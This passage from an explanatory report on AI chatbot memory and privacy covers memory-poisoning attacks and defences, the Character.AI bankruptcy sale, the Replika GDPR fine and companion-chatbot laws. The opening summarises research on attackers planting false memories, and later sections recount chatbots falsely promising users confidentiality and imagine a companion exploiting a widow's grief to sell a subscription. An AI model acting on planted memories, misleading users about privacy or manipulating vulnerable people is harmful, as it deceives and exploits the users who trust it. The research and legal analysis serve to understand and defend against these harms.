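The success of an attack also depends on how the chatbot stores its memories. *MemPoison* (2026) found that, without a defence, poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of answers towards the attacker's goal. Systems that kept passages intact were the most vulnerable. Summarising weakened the planted text somewhat, and breaking it into separate facts weakened it more.

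Some published attacks are also unrealistic. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker already has access to the memory or the user's account, or can get the same text saved hundreds of times. An attacker who can log in as the user can steal from the memory without poisoning it.

Defences can work well, but their effectiveness varies by model. Pulipaka and colleagues added an instruction telling the chatbot not to form memories from outside content. A simple version stopped the attack completely on Gemini, but GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false memories. A version that software refined through repeated testing did much better, as the table shows, and still let users save memories on purpose. But on Kimi, an attacker who knew about the defence could usually get around it.

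Providers can also check memories as the system saves them. Seo and colleagues built a filter that caught 82.1% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the genuine ones. If 10 of 1,000 entries were planted, it would catch about eight of them and flag about 55 genuine ones. Deleting every flagged entry would make the chatbot forget a lot of real information, and users asked to review each one might soon stop reading the warnings.

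### What users can see and delete

Users can check for planted memories more easily than they once could. In 2025, ChatGPT users could manage their saved memories but couldn't see or change the separate profile that ChatGPT built from their past chats, according to Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025). Users can now correct the summary that ChatGPT shows them, though it is incomplete. ChatGPT may also list the memories, chats or files it used to personalise a reply, but OpenAI says this list can leave things out too. Users can easily delete a strange saved memory if they notice it, but a planted recommendation could be harder to find if it affects replies without appearing in the summary.

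A saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, so to remove a planted memory, the user must find and delete both the memory and the chat in which the assistant read the malicious page. If the user deletes only the memory, the system might pick up the same claim again from the old chat.

Users who have the setting "Reference chat history" can turn it off to stop ChatGPT from drawing on past chats. OpenAI then schedules the information it remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days, but keeps the chats themselves. It also keeps saved memories, which users have to delete separately. Turning off memory altogether also leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for removal from its systems within 30 days, except chats it keeps for security or legal duties and chats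 it has already separated from the account. It may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Opening an unfamiliar document in a temporary chat is safer, because temporary chats don't create memories. But they can use existing memories, including any that an attacker has planted, unless the user selects the unpersonalised option before starting.

### Companion apps have had less scrutiny

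No published study seems to have tried to steal or plant memories in Replika or Character.AI. Researchers have mostly tested companion apps for harmful replies. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), for example, had nine invented users talk to both apps. On Character.AI, 35.7% of the replies were harmful, most often when the chatbot supported or mirrored a user's risky intentions. *CompanionSafe* (2026) also focuses on what happens within conversations. Oversecured's audit found an app in which an attacker could add fake messages to the chat, but it didn't test whether these would end up in the companion's memory.

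A companion that can't open web pages or read email gives an attacker fewer ways to tamper with its memory than ChatGPT does. But it may store far more intimate information, and a false memory could do damage even if it doesn't promote a product. A jealous ex-partner with access to the user's phone could tell the companion that the user's friends secretly despise them, and the companion might bring this up for months. On Character.AI, users write many of the characters, and someone could write one that presses people for particular secrets, though they would still need a way to get the answers out of the app.

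## The bankruptcy sale of Character.AI's chat histories

Someone can also try to buy other people's intimate conversations lawfully, together with the app that recorded them. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is trying to sell or license most of what it owns, according to the Character.AI team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under the proposed deal, a new owner would get adult users' accounts and chats. As of 6 December, the Delaware bankruptcy court had not approved the sale and was due to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

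Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, filed under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep running under court supervision while it deals with its debts. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by October the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month while defending itself against lawsuits and investigations over the safety of its chatbots. The app still had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a US Justice Department court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

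### A first bid of $10 million

Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology. The licence covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models, according to Faisal. The company then looked for someone to buy the rest.

On 14 November it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, the buyer would pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities in exchange for the app and website, the AI models, the brand, nine patents, users' account information and chats, advertising data, and the accounts through which Character.AI earns money from other companies' ads.

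Bankruptcy lawyers call such an opening bidder a stalking horse. Its offer sets a minimum for the auction, and in return it usually gets a fee, in this case $350,000, if somebody else wins.

At first the company kept the bidder's backers secret. In late November, the judge accepted the opening bid on the condition that the company name them, and the company identified the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). It is ordinary to form a new company for a single purchase, but it meant that for more than a week the public could not check what the likely new owner had done with people's data before.

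### What bankruptcy law says about personal data

American bankruptcy law has had a rule on selling customers' data since 2005. Congress added it after Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' details, tried to sell its customer list when it failed in 2000. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

The rule applies if a company has told customers that it won't pass their personal information to outsiders, and if that policy is still in effect on the day it files for bankruptcy. The company can then sell the information in only two ways:

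- The sale is consistent with the policy.
- The court approves the sale after a hearing, with advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman. The judge must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown that the sale would break some other law.

Rijo's *Explaining consumer privacy ombudsman* (2026) describes the ombudsman as a neutral expert who advises the court. The ombudsman can speak at the hearing and report on the company's privacy policy, what customers would gain or lose from the sale, and how the parties could reduce the harm. But the ombudsman can't veto a sale or order anyone to delete data, so the advice takes effect only if the judge or the parties adopt it.

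Buyers in a bankruptcy sale sometimes get only part of a company's customer data. When the electronics chain RadioShack went bankrupt in 2015, state officials objected to the sale of its customer records, and an ombudsman took part in the case. The buyer got only a small part of the data, mainly recent email addresses, and customers could opt out.

### Did the privacy policy allow a sale?

The first route depends on whether Character.AI's privacy policy permits the transfer. The company argues that it already does, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). State attorneys general cite the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The office of the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcy cases, called the policy "ambiguous".

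Both sides could be reading the policy accurately. Many companies promise not to sell personal data and then make an exception, later in the same policy, for the sale of the whole business. A lawyer may find these terms compatible, but a user who read only the promise would be surprised.

Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the Trustee's office also wanted the company to put earlier versions of the policy on record and explain how it had told users about changes. The bankruptcy rule depends on the policy in effect on the day of the filing, but some of the chats may be years old, and the users who wrote them may have agreed to different wording.

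Character.AI's chatbots also told users that their conversations were private. When asked about privacy, one called itself "a safe, confidential space to share openly", according to the Trustee's filing. In tests by two consumer groups, a chatbot posing as a therapist said that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. A judge may well refuse to treat statements that a model made up as the company's privacy policy. They are more useful under consumer protection law, as evidence that the company misled its users.

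The bankruptcy rule's definition of personal information is another difficulty. It covers names, home and email addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and other details that would identify someone or allow others to contact them, and it dates from a time when customer data mostly meant mailing lists. Someone's description of a panic attack fits the definition poorly, though they would probably mind losing control of it far more than their email address. The Trustee's office took a broader view, saying that an ombudsman was particularly needed for data on minors, health data and anything else users would reasonably expect to be private.

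On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. After the states pressed for one, the court ordered the appointment, and by 18 November the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice. She then had less than three weeks before the hearing to assess the transfer of millions of people's conversations.

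### The contract of 16 November

The judge was set to overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026). The company then published a template contract for bidders that left out all nine conditions that 39 states and Washington, D.C. had set for user data, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026).

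The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November had more about privacy, but the additions did little for users. Rijo (2026) describes its terms in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The buyer wanted a court order allowing chats and account data to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", which would include the people who wrote the chats. The order also had to free the buyer from liability for anything that happened between users and chatbots before the sale, and it could not impose obligations that the buyer hadn't accepted.

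The contract also contained new statements by Character Technologies about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. These statements, which lawyers call representations, expire when the sale closes. Users lose no rights when that happens, because a seller makes representations to the buyer, who can back out or claim money if they turn out to be false. Representations often expire at closing in bankruptcy sales, since the seller will soon have nothing left to pay claims with.

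The more serious gap is that the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after closing. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) likewise reports that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Ordinary law would still apply. A new owner that lied to users about their data could face a consumer protection case, and some states give residents the right to have their data deleted. But a written promise to the court would be easier to enforce than these general laws, because a regulator relying on them would first have to find out about the problem and then prove that it broke one of them.

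### The states' objection

Later in November, a bipartisan coalition of 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to reject the terms. The coalition included Kentucky, which was already suing the company. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) dates the filing to Monday 23 November, while Jones gives 20 November.

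According to the coalition, the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address. The data also included the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. The press release doesn't explain what the scores measure. If they mark people who talked about suicide or self-harm, a manipulator could use them to find vulnerable users without searching the chats.

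The attorneys general complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's existing privacy policies, honour requests to delete data, or tell anyone before handing the data to an affiliate or a later owner. They also found it odd that the only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, since the company had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder.

Children's data gave the states their strongest legal argument. Under a federal privacy law, a company must get verified consent from a parent before it passes on the personal details of a child under 13. If the judge has to use the second route, evidence that the sale would break this law could be enough to stop the sale of the children's data. Most of the 2.1 million accounts may belong to teenagers, whom that law doesn't protect, but the states also argued that the chatbot service itself appeared to violate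 state laws against unfair and deceptive practices.

The coalition wanted any sale to leave out children's chats and other sensitive data and to include conditions protecting users, but it did not ask the court to forbid every sale. Leaving out all sensitive data would be hard because confessions are scattered through ordinary conversations and role-play. Someone, or more likely a language model, would have to read the chats to find them.

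Jones argues that the court should also pause the sale of the AI models until it is clear how the company built them. If the company trained them on data it had no right to collect, removing the chats from the sale would not remove what the models had learned from them.

### The auction and the company's answer

At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs raised its cash offer from $10 million to $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The next day, Character Technologies announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid worth more than $32 million in cash and "other valuable consideration", in the Character.AI team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company did not explain what the non-cash part was. Another bidder, Immersive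 Holdings, will be entitled to buy the platform if the deal falls through.

In the announcement, the company denied that it was selling data "to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs wanted to keep running the platform, and that user information was moving with it so people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them.

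The company has a point about continuity. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may care more about keeping it than about who owns the servers, and a sale without the chats would leave the character with no record of their conversations. A data broker, which sells information about people, would also have little use for an expensive chatbot service.

But the buyer is paying for the chats as well as the app, and it could use them for more than keeping the app running. It could study them to work out which users are most likely to pay, or use them to choose ads. It also doesn't need to receive every chat at once to keep the service going. It could ask users for permission when they next log in and receive only the histories of those who agree. Active users could then keep their histories, and the conversations of people who left the app years ago would not be passed on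 without their knowledge.

### Did the final deal change the terms?

The exclusion of minors is the largest change in favour of users. The table compares the November contract with what the company announced on 2 December.

| Subject | November contract | December announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million in cash, plus some liabilities | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |
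| Accounts of under-18s | Included, according to the states | Excluded, with their data |
| Adults' chats | Transfer without further consent | Transfer with the platform; consent not mentioned |
| Buyer's privacy duties after closing | None stated | A general commitment to high privacy standards |

The announcement therefore leaves open whether the final contract still has the terms on consent and later privacy duties. A stated commitment to high standards is better than nothing, but it doesn't specify what the buyer may do with the chats or whether it may resell them. The judge could add conditions on use and resale when he rules on the sale. If they went beyond what the buyer had agreed to, and the November terms still applied, the buyer could presumably withdraw.

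The exclusion of minors also depends on Character.AI knowing which users are minors. The company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations in 2025, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. This gave teenagers who wanted to keep talking to their characters a reason to claim to be older. The company checks ages, but the chats of any teenager it has mistaken for an adult would be transferred along with the adults' chats. Some adults' histories may also include chats from when they were children.

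The company didn't say that it would delete the chats left out of the sale, and it may have to keep some as evidence for lawsuits. Those chats would then be held by a bankrupt company that had sold its app and whose staff, Disney has said, will mostly be hired by Disney. Someone would still have to pay to keep them secure, and they may be the most sensitive chats in the collection.

The company expects the sale to close around 31 December. Until then, adults who don't want their chats transferred can delete their accounts, and users can also request a copy of their data, according to Bradbury's *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* (2026). Former users who have forgotten they had an account are unlikely to do this in time.

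### Why $1.18 is not the price of a chat history

Dividing the winning bid by the number of accounts gives a striking figure:

$24.7 million ÷ 21 million = about $1.18 per account

Using the full value of the bid gives about $1.52 per account. Excluding minors' accounts and dividing by the remaining 18.9 million gives about $1.31 and $1.69, but none of these figures is the price the buyer is paying for a person's chats.

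The money also buys the brand, the app, the models, the patents and a business with paying customers. The buyer takes on some of the company's liabilities and a service that has been losing money. At the rate of loss before the bankruptcy, $24.7 million would have covered about three months of losses. Dividing by the number of accounts is also unreliable, because the states counted only accounts in the United States, and many may be inactive.

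The chats' value to the buyer is how much less it would have bid without them, but nobody has published that lower bid. As an invented example, if the buyer would have paid $20 million for everything else, the chats would have added $4.7 million, or about 25 cents for each adult account. Even that amount would mostly reflect the value of not losing customers.

The price is also a poor measure of the harm a chat history could do. A chat history worth a few cents to an app owner could be worth thousands of dollars to a blackmailer, and the user who wrote it might pay even more to keep it secret.

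Smirks and Pangs has just bought an unprofitable app, so it needs to earn more from users or spend less. It could do this harmlessly, by cutting costs or charging for better models. It could also show more ads or make its characters clingier, using the chats to identify the most attached users, though there is no evidence that it plans to.

### How 23andMe's customers got more protection

The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Its case also involved an ombudsman and worried state officials. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling genetic data without each customer's consent. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won the bidding and paid $305 million. That is about $20 per customer, though this isn't a price for the data either.

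TTAM promised to follow 23andMe's privacy policies, let customers delete their data, email them before the sale closed and set up a privacy advisory board. The court approved the deal in June 2025 without requiring new consent from every customer. By then, about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data.

The officials in that case had stronger legal grounds because several American states have laws specifically about genetic data. Most states give intimate chats no such special status. Smirks and Pangs could still make the same promises as TTAM, and a buyer that really does only want to run the app would give up little by making them.

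### When a court orders a provider to hand over chats

Outsiders can also obtain chat logs through lawsuits that don't involve the users who wrote them. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. It wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence because they could show how often the chatbot reproduced the newspaper's work.

In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper and other publishers in the case feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete the evidence. The order covered Temporary Chats and chats that users had deleted, but not the chats of ChatGPT Enterprise customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats under the order ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

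The publishers then asked for the conversations themselves. OpenAI offered to search a random sample of 20 million for those relevant to the case, and said that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with it. In November, Wang ordered the company to hand over the whole sample after removing identifying details. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so it excluded chats that people wrote and deleted in the summer of 2025.

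The publishers' lawyers got far less freedom than the November contract gave the buyer. A court order limits who can see the conversations and what they can use them for, and the lawyers have no account through which to contact the users. But removing names and email addresses doesn't make a long conversation anonymous if the writer has described their job, town and divorce. Zaman and Garimella found that a model can often infer traits such as gender even without the messages that state them.

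Users had almost no say. In June 2025, one ChatGPT user asked to join the case to object to the preservation order, and Wang denied the request.

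## The Replika fine and European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a provider to have a legal justification for using people's chats, whether or not anyone objects. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the law to block Replika in 2023 and later to fine the app's maker, the American company Luka.

### What the Garante found

The Garante began investigating after press reports about Replika. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children in particular, and Luka cut off access there. In June the authority suspended the order on six conditions, including an updated privacy policy, an age check and an easy way for users to have their data deleted.

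Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that followed, lists three groups of violations, all concerning Replika as it was on the day of the block.

| Violation | What the Garante found | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No identified legal basis | The privacy policy gave general grounds for using data without linking them to particular uses, and none for developing the AI model | Fixed |
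| Poor information | The policy was only in English, gave no storage periods and did not clearly say that Replika was for adults | Partly fixed |
| No age checks | Luka asked for a name, email address and gender, and did not block users who said they were minors | Partly fixed |

The new age check was easy to get around. Replika was supposed to refuse a second attempt for 24 hours, but people could try again in a browser's private mode with a different email address. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep the account.

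The Garante dropped its allegations about children's consent because Luka did not offer Replika to children. It gave the company 30 days to fix the remaining problems. The published decision omits the fine and the reasons for its size, but the Garante's press release, *AI*, puts it at €5 million.

Luka was fined for collecting intimate conversations without properly justifying or explaining what it did with them, and without keeping children out. None of the violations involved manipulating users or using their disclosures against them.

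### Luka's defence and appeal

Luka made its arguments in letters in 2023 and did not answer the formal allegations in 2024. It said its contract with users justified processing their messages to run the chatbot, and its own "legitimate interest" justified developing the model. For development, it used people's reactions and ratings and short snippets of conversation, after removing names and contact details and shuffling the snippets. It also said it didn't use chats for advertising.

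The Garante found that Luka had failed to identify these justifications by February 2023, but did not decide whether they were valid. In May 2025 it announced a second inquiry, into how Luka had trained the model, what data it had used and whether it had anonymized the data.

Luka also claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, so the Dutch authority would have led the case. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka had neither named the Dutch company nor provided any documents, and its terms of service described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

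Luka has appealed, and no ruling seems to have been published. The Garante has already lost one case over a similar dispute. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled its €15 million fine on OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had followed the GDPR.

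OpenAI had set up an Irish company nine months before that fine. Luka's position looks weaker unless the company can produce evidence of its Dutch base. But if Luka wins on jurisdiction, the court may never consider how the company treated its users' chats.

The emergency block had a quicker effect than the fine. By the end of March 2023, less than two months after the block and two years before the fine, Luka reported that it had added an age check.

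### A separate justification for each use

The GDPR allows six legal bases for using personal data. The three that matter most for chats are consent, necessity for a contract, and a legitimate interest that the user's own interests don't outweigh. A provider must also state its purposes when it collects the data and can't later use the data for a purpose incompatible with them.

In an invented case, a woman tells her companion app that her husband died in March. The provider could use this message in several ways:

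- **Replying.** The app has to process the message to answer it, so the contract covers this.
- **Remembering.** The contract may cover this too, if memory is part of the service she signed up for. The provider still can't keep the information for longer than it needs it.
- **Training.** Developing a better model is a separate purpose. The provider might rely on legitimate interest, but it would have to weigh that interest against hers.
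- **Selling.** The provider could use her bereavement to decide when to offer a subscription. This is the hardest use to justify.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted contractual necessity narrowly. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it said the processing of personal data must be objectively indispensable to the service. A companion chatbot can talk to a widow without timing sales offers to her grief, so the provider would probably need her consent to use her data that way. In another Meta case, in 2024, the court ruled that a social network can't target advertising using all the personal data it has, without limits on time or type of data. Legal risks like these may help explain why Meta and OpenAI at first held back some uses of chats for advertising in Europe.

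A provider needs an additional justification to process special category data, such as information about health or sex life. For a companion app, this will usually be explicit consent. Luka argued that users gave this consent by sharing such information spontaneously.

That argument is weak, because consent under the GDPR must be informed and refer to a specific purpose, and explicit consent requires a clear statement of agreement. Someone who tells a chatbot that they have bipolar disorder has not agreed that the company may store that fact for years or use it to develop a product. A provider could ask for agreement when people sign up, but many would probably click through without reading.

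The Garante raised a possible breach of the special category rules in its 2023 order but left it out of the formal allegations in 2024. It therefore never ruled on Luka's argument about consent.

### When an inference counts as sensitive data

A chat can fall under the stricter rules even if the user never states anything sensitive. The Court of Justice has taken this view in three cases:

- In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations, including their partners' names, appeared online. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the court treated publishing it as processing special category data.
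- In the 2023 Meta case, it held that data on visits to certain websites can be special category data if it reveals a sensitive trait. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it.
- In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even without a prescription, although the customer might be buying for someone else.

Chat logs contain many similar clues, such as a passing mention of a mother's diabetes drug. The rules apply even if the provider's inferences are often wrong. In the Meta case, the court added that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the stricter rules apply to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. On that reading, the stricter rules would cover almost any long companion chat.

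It remains unclear how strong an inference has to be. If even a very weak one were enough, a shopping list could count as health data, which a court might hesitate to accept.

The GDPR's list of specially protected data includes health but not grief or loneliness. A user who writes "I haven't slept since he died" reveals a health problem, but one who writes "I miss him every evening" probably doesn't. The stricter rules may therefore not cover some of the disclosures that would be most useful to a manipulator.

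### Could the AI Act stop a companion that exploits grief?

The EU's AI Act bans manipulation more directly. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the Act was not designed with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. Two of its bans could still apply.

Suppose the widow's free trial ends tonight. Her companion writes, "You've already lost one person who loved you. Please don't lose me too," and shows a button for a €70 annual subscription, and she pays. A regulator would have to prove every element in the table to establish a breach of the ban on manipulative techniques.

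| Element | How hard it would be to prove |
|---|---|
| Someone sold, supplied or used an AI system in the EU | Easy |
| The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The chat log shows the message, but the company may say that nobody planned it |
| The aim or effect was to distort her behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision | Hard, since she knew the price and what she was buying |
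| She made a decision she would not otherwise have made | Hard for one person, easier with data on many users |
| This caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to | Very hard if she lost only €70 |

The word "purposefully" could cause a long argument. A model may have picked up the line from romantic fiction, as companion apps may have done with some of their clingy farewells. Under the Act's preamble, a provider need not have intended to cause significant harm, but that doesn't settle whether the technique itself must be deliberate. Internal messages praising the line's effect on sales would help a regulator a great deal.

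To show that the message changed her decision, a regulator would need to compare its effect with that of other messages. Companies often test different sales messages on similar groups of users. If 9% of bereaved users subscribed after this message and 4% after a neutral one, this message probably changed the decision of about 5 in every 100. The comparison wouldn't show that the widow was one of them, or that the message impaired anyone's judgement, because an honest discount could also raise sales. A regulator would therefore have to examine the messages as well as the sales.

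The harm requirement is probably the biggest obstacle. The Act covers serious psychological and financial harm, including harm that builds up over time. A widow who spent thousands of euros, or stopped seeing her friends because the companion kept prompting her to return, would have a much stronger case than one who bought a single subscription. Psychological harm would be difficult to prove because bereaved people often feel worse for other reasons.

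The second ban concerns exploiting vulnerability. Here a regulator doesn't have to prove a manipulative technique, but it must show that:

1. the system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation;
2. the aim or effect was to materially distort the person's behaviour; and
3. this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

Bereavement by itself fits the first element poorly. A lasting depression might count as a disability, and the widow's age might matter if she were 85. Otherwise, a regulator would have to argue that losing her husband had put her in a vulnerable social situation. The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such situations.

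Ordinary consumer law may suit her case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has long banned aggressive sales practices, and one factor in judging them is whether a trader knowingly exploited a serious misfortune. A regulator would have to show undue pressure on her choice, but not significant harm. If the model alone had processed her message, the company would probably dispute that it "knew" about the death.

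### The AI Act's timetable

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and regulators have been able to impose fines since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

Amendments in 2026 delayed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They did not delay the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability. No regulator seems to have announced a fine under either ban.

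### Political messages based on private chats

The EU has had separate rules on political advertising since October 2025. A company may use personal data to target a political ad online only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, it can't use profiling based on special category data, which includes political opinions. A provider therefore couldn't sell a political party access to users whose chats suggest they are wavering socialists.

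Whether the rules cover a chatbot's own answers depends mostly on why it gives them. The law defines political advertising as a message that is normally paid for, produced in-house or part of a campaign, and that either comes from a political actor or is designed to influence a vote. If a party paid a provider to have its chatbot recommend a candidate, that would almost certainly be political advertising. The same might be true if the provider secretly instructed the chatbot to favour a candidate for its own reasons, since the law covers in-house work.

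A user may also ask whom to vote for and get a slanted answer because of the model's training. If nobody designed the slant, the answer probably isn't advertising. But an outsider might not be able to distinguish it from a paid or planned recommendation, so a regulator would need to see the provider's instructions and contracts.

Under the AI Act, systems intended to influence how people vote are also high-risk, but the duties for these systems are among those delayed until December 2027.

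### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It would ban all kinds of businesses from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could investigate some widespread violations itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

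The proposal's new definition of a vulnerable consumer may help the widow most. It would include people whose judgement is impaired by a "specific misfortune", which describes bereavement far better than the AI Act's categories do. The proposal would also ban manipulative interfaces whether or not they cause significant harm. A regulator could argue that a companion's sales message is part of the app's interface, though no court has tested this.

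The proposed advertising rules are narrower. Companies would not be allowed to target ads by profiling people with special category data, or by profiling users they know to be minors. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerability, but the proposed article on advertising omits it. An ad aimed at lonely people could therefore fall outside that article if the company had inferred nothing about their health or another special category trait.

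In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. The European Parliament and the EU's governments have yet to take positions on the proposal. The rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force, so 2028 is the earliest realistic date.

A separate proposal from September 2026, the KIDS Act, covers companion chatbots directly. Providers whose chatbots are accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies." By default, the chatbots also couldn't use information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh notes that a companion that had no record of a child's suicidal thoughts from one day could miss a warning the next.

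The four-week and five-day trials found little evidence that memory makes adults more attached, though children may react differently. The restriction could still prevent a companion from bringing up a child's old fears to keep the child talking. But it covers only what the chatbot may reuse, so the provider could keep the original chats unless other rules required it to delete them.

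## Companion chatbot laws in the United States and China

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so an American provider usually doesn't have to justify each use it makes of a user's chats. Several states have passed laws on companion chatbots since 2025, but most of these regulate what the chatbot says and don't restrict what the provider does with the chats. China regulates both the chatbot's replies and the provider's use of chats.

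### Whom the laws cover

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use ChatGPT for much more than that, so the law probably covers it.

New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, is narrower. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that remembers past sessions or preferences to personalise its replies, asks emotional questions unprompted, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot apparently has to do all three, so one that never asks about feelings unprompted may fall outside the law. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Most people who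 confide in AI use general chatbots, and the providers of these chatbots could use this exemption to argue that the law doesn't apply to them.

Utah's law, in force since May 2025, covers only mental health chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (Utah Legislature, 2025) defines these as chatbots that hold conversations similar to those with a therapist and that the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. An app sold as a friend may not be covered, even if its users mostly talk about their depression.

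Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued China's final rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated them in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt unless they involve such interaction. The rules probably don't reach providers based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

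The table sorts the four laws' provisions by subject. The first three rows concern the conversation, and the last two concern the data.

| Subject | California | New York | Utah | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users they face a machine | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors, with reminders every three hours | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | Before first use, after seven days away and whenever asked | Always, with extra reminders for users who seem dependent |
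| Crisis response | Refer users to crisis services | Refer users to crisis services | No rule | Intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
| Engagement tactics | Break reminders for known minors | No rule | No rule | No inducing dependence, psychological manipulation or obstructing exits; time reminders every two hours |
| Use of chats for training or ads | No rule | No rule | No using chats to target ads; no rule on training | No training on sensitive data without separate consent; no specific rule on ads |
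| Sale of chats | No rule | No rule | Banned, with narrow exceptions for health information | No passing chats to third parties without consent, unless the law provides otherwise |

### Engagement tactics and crises

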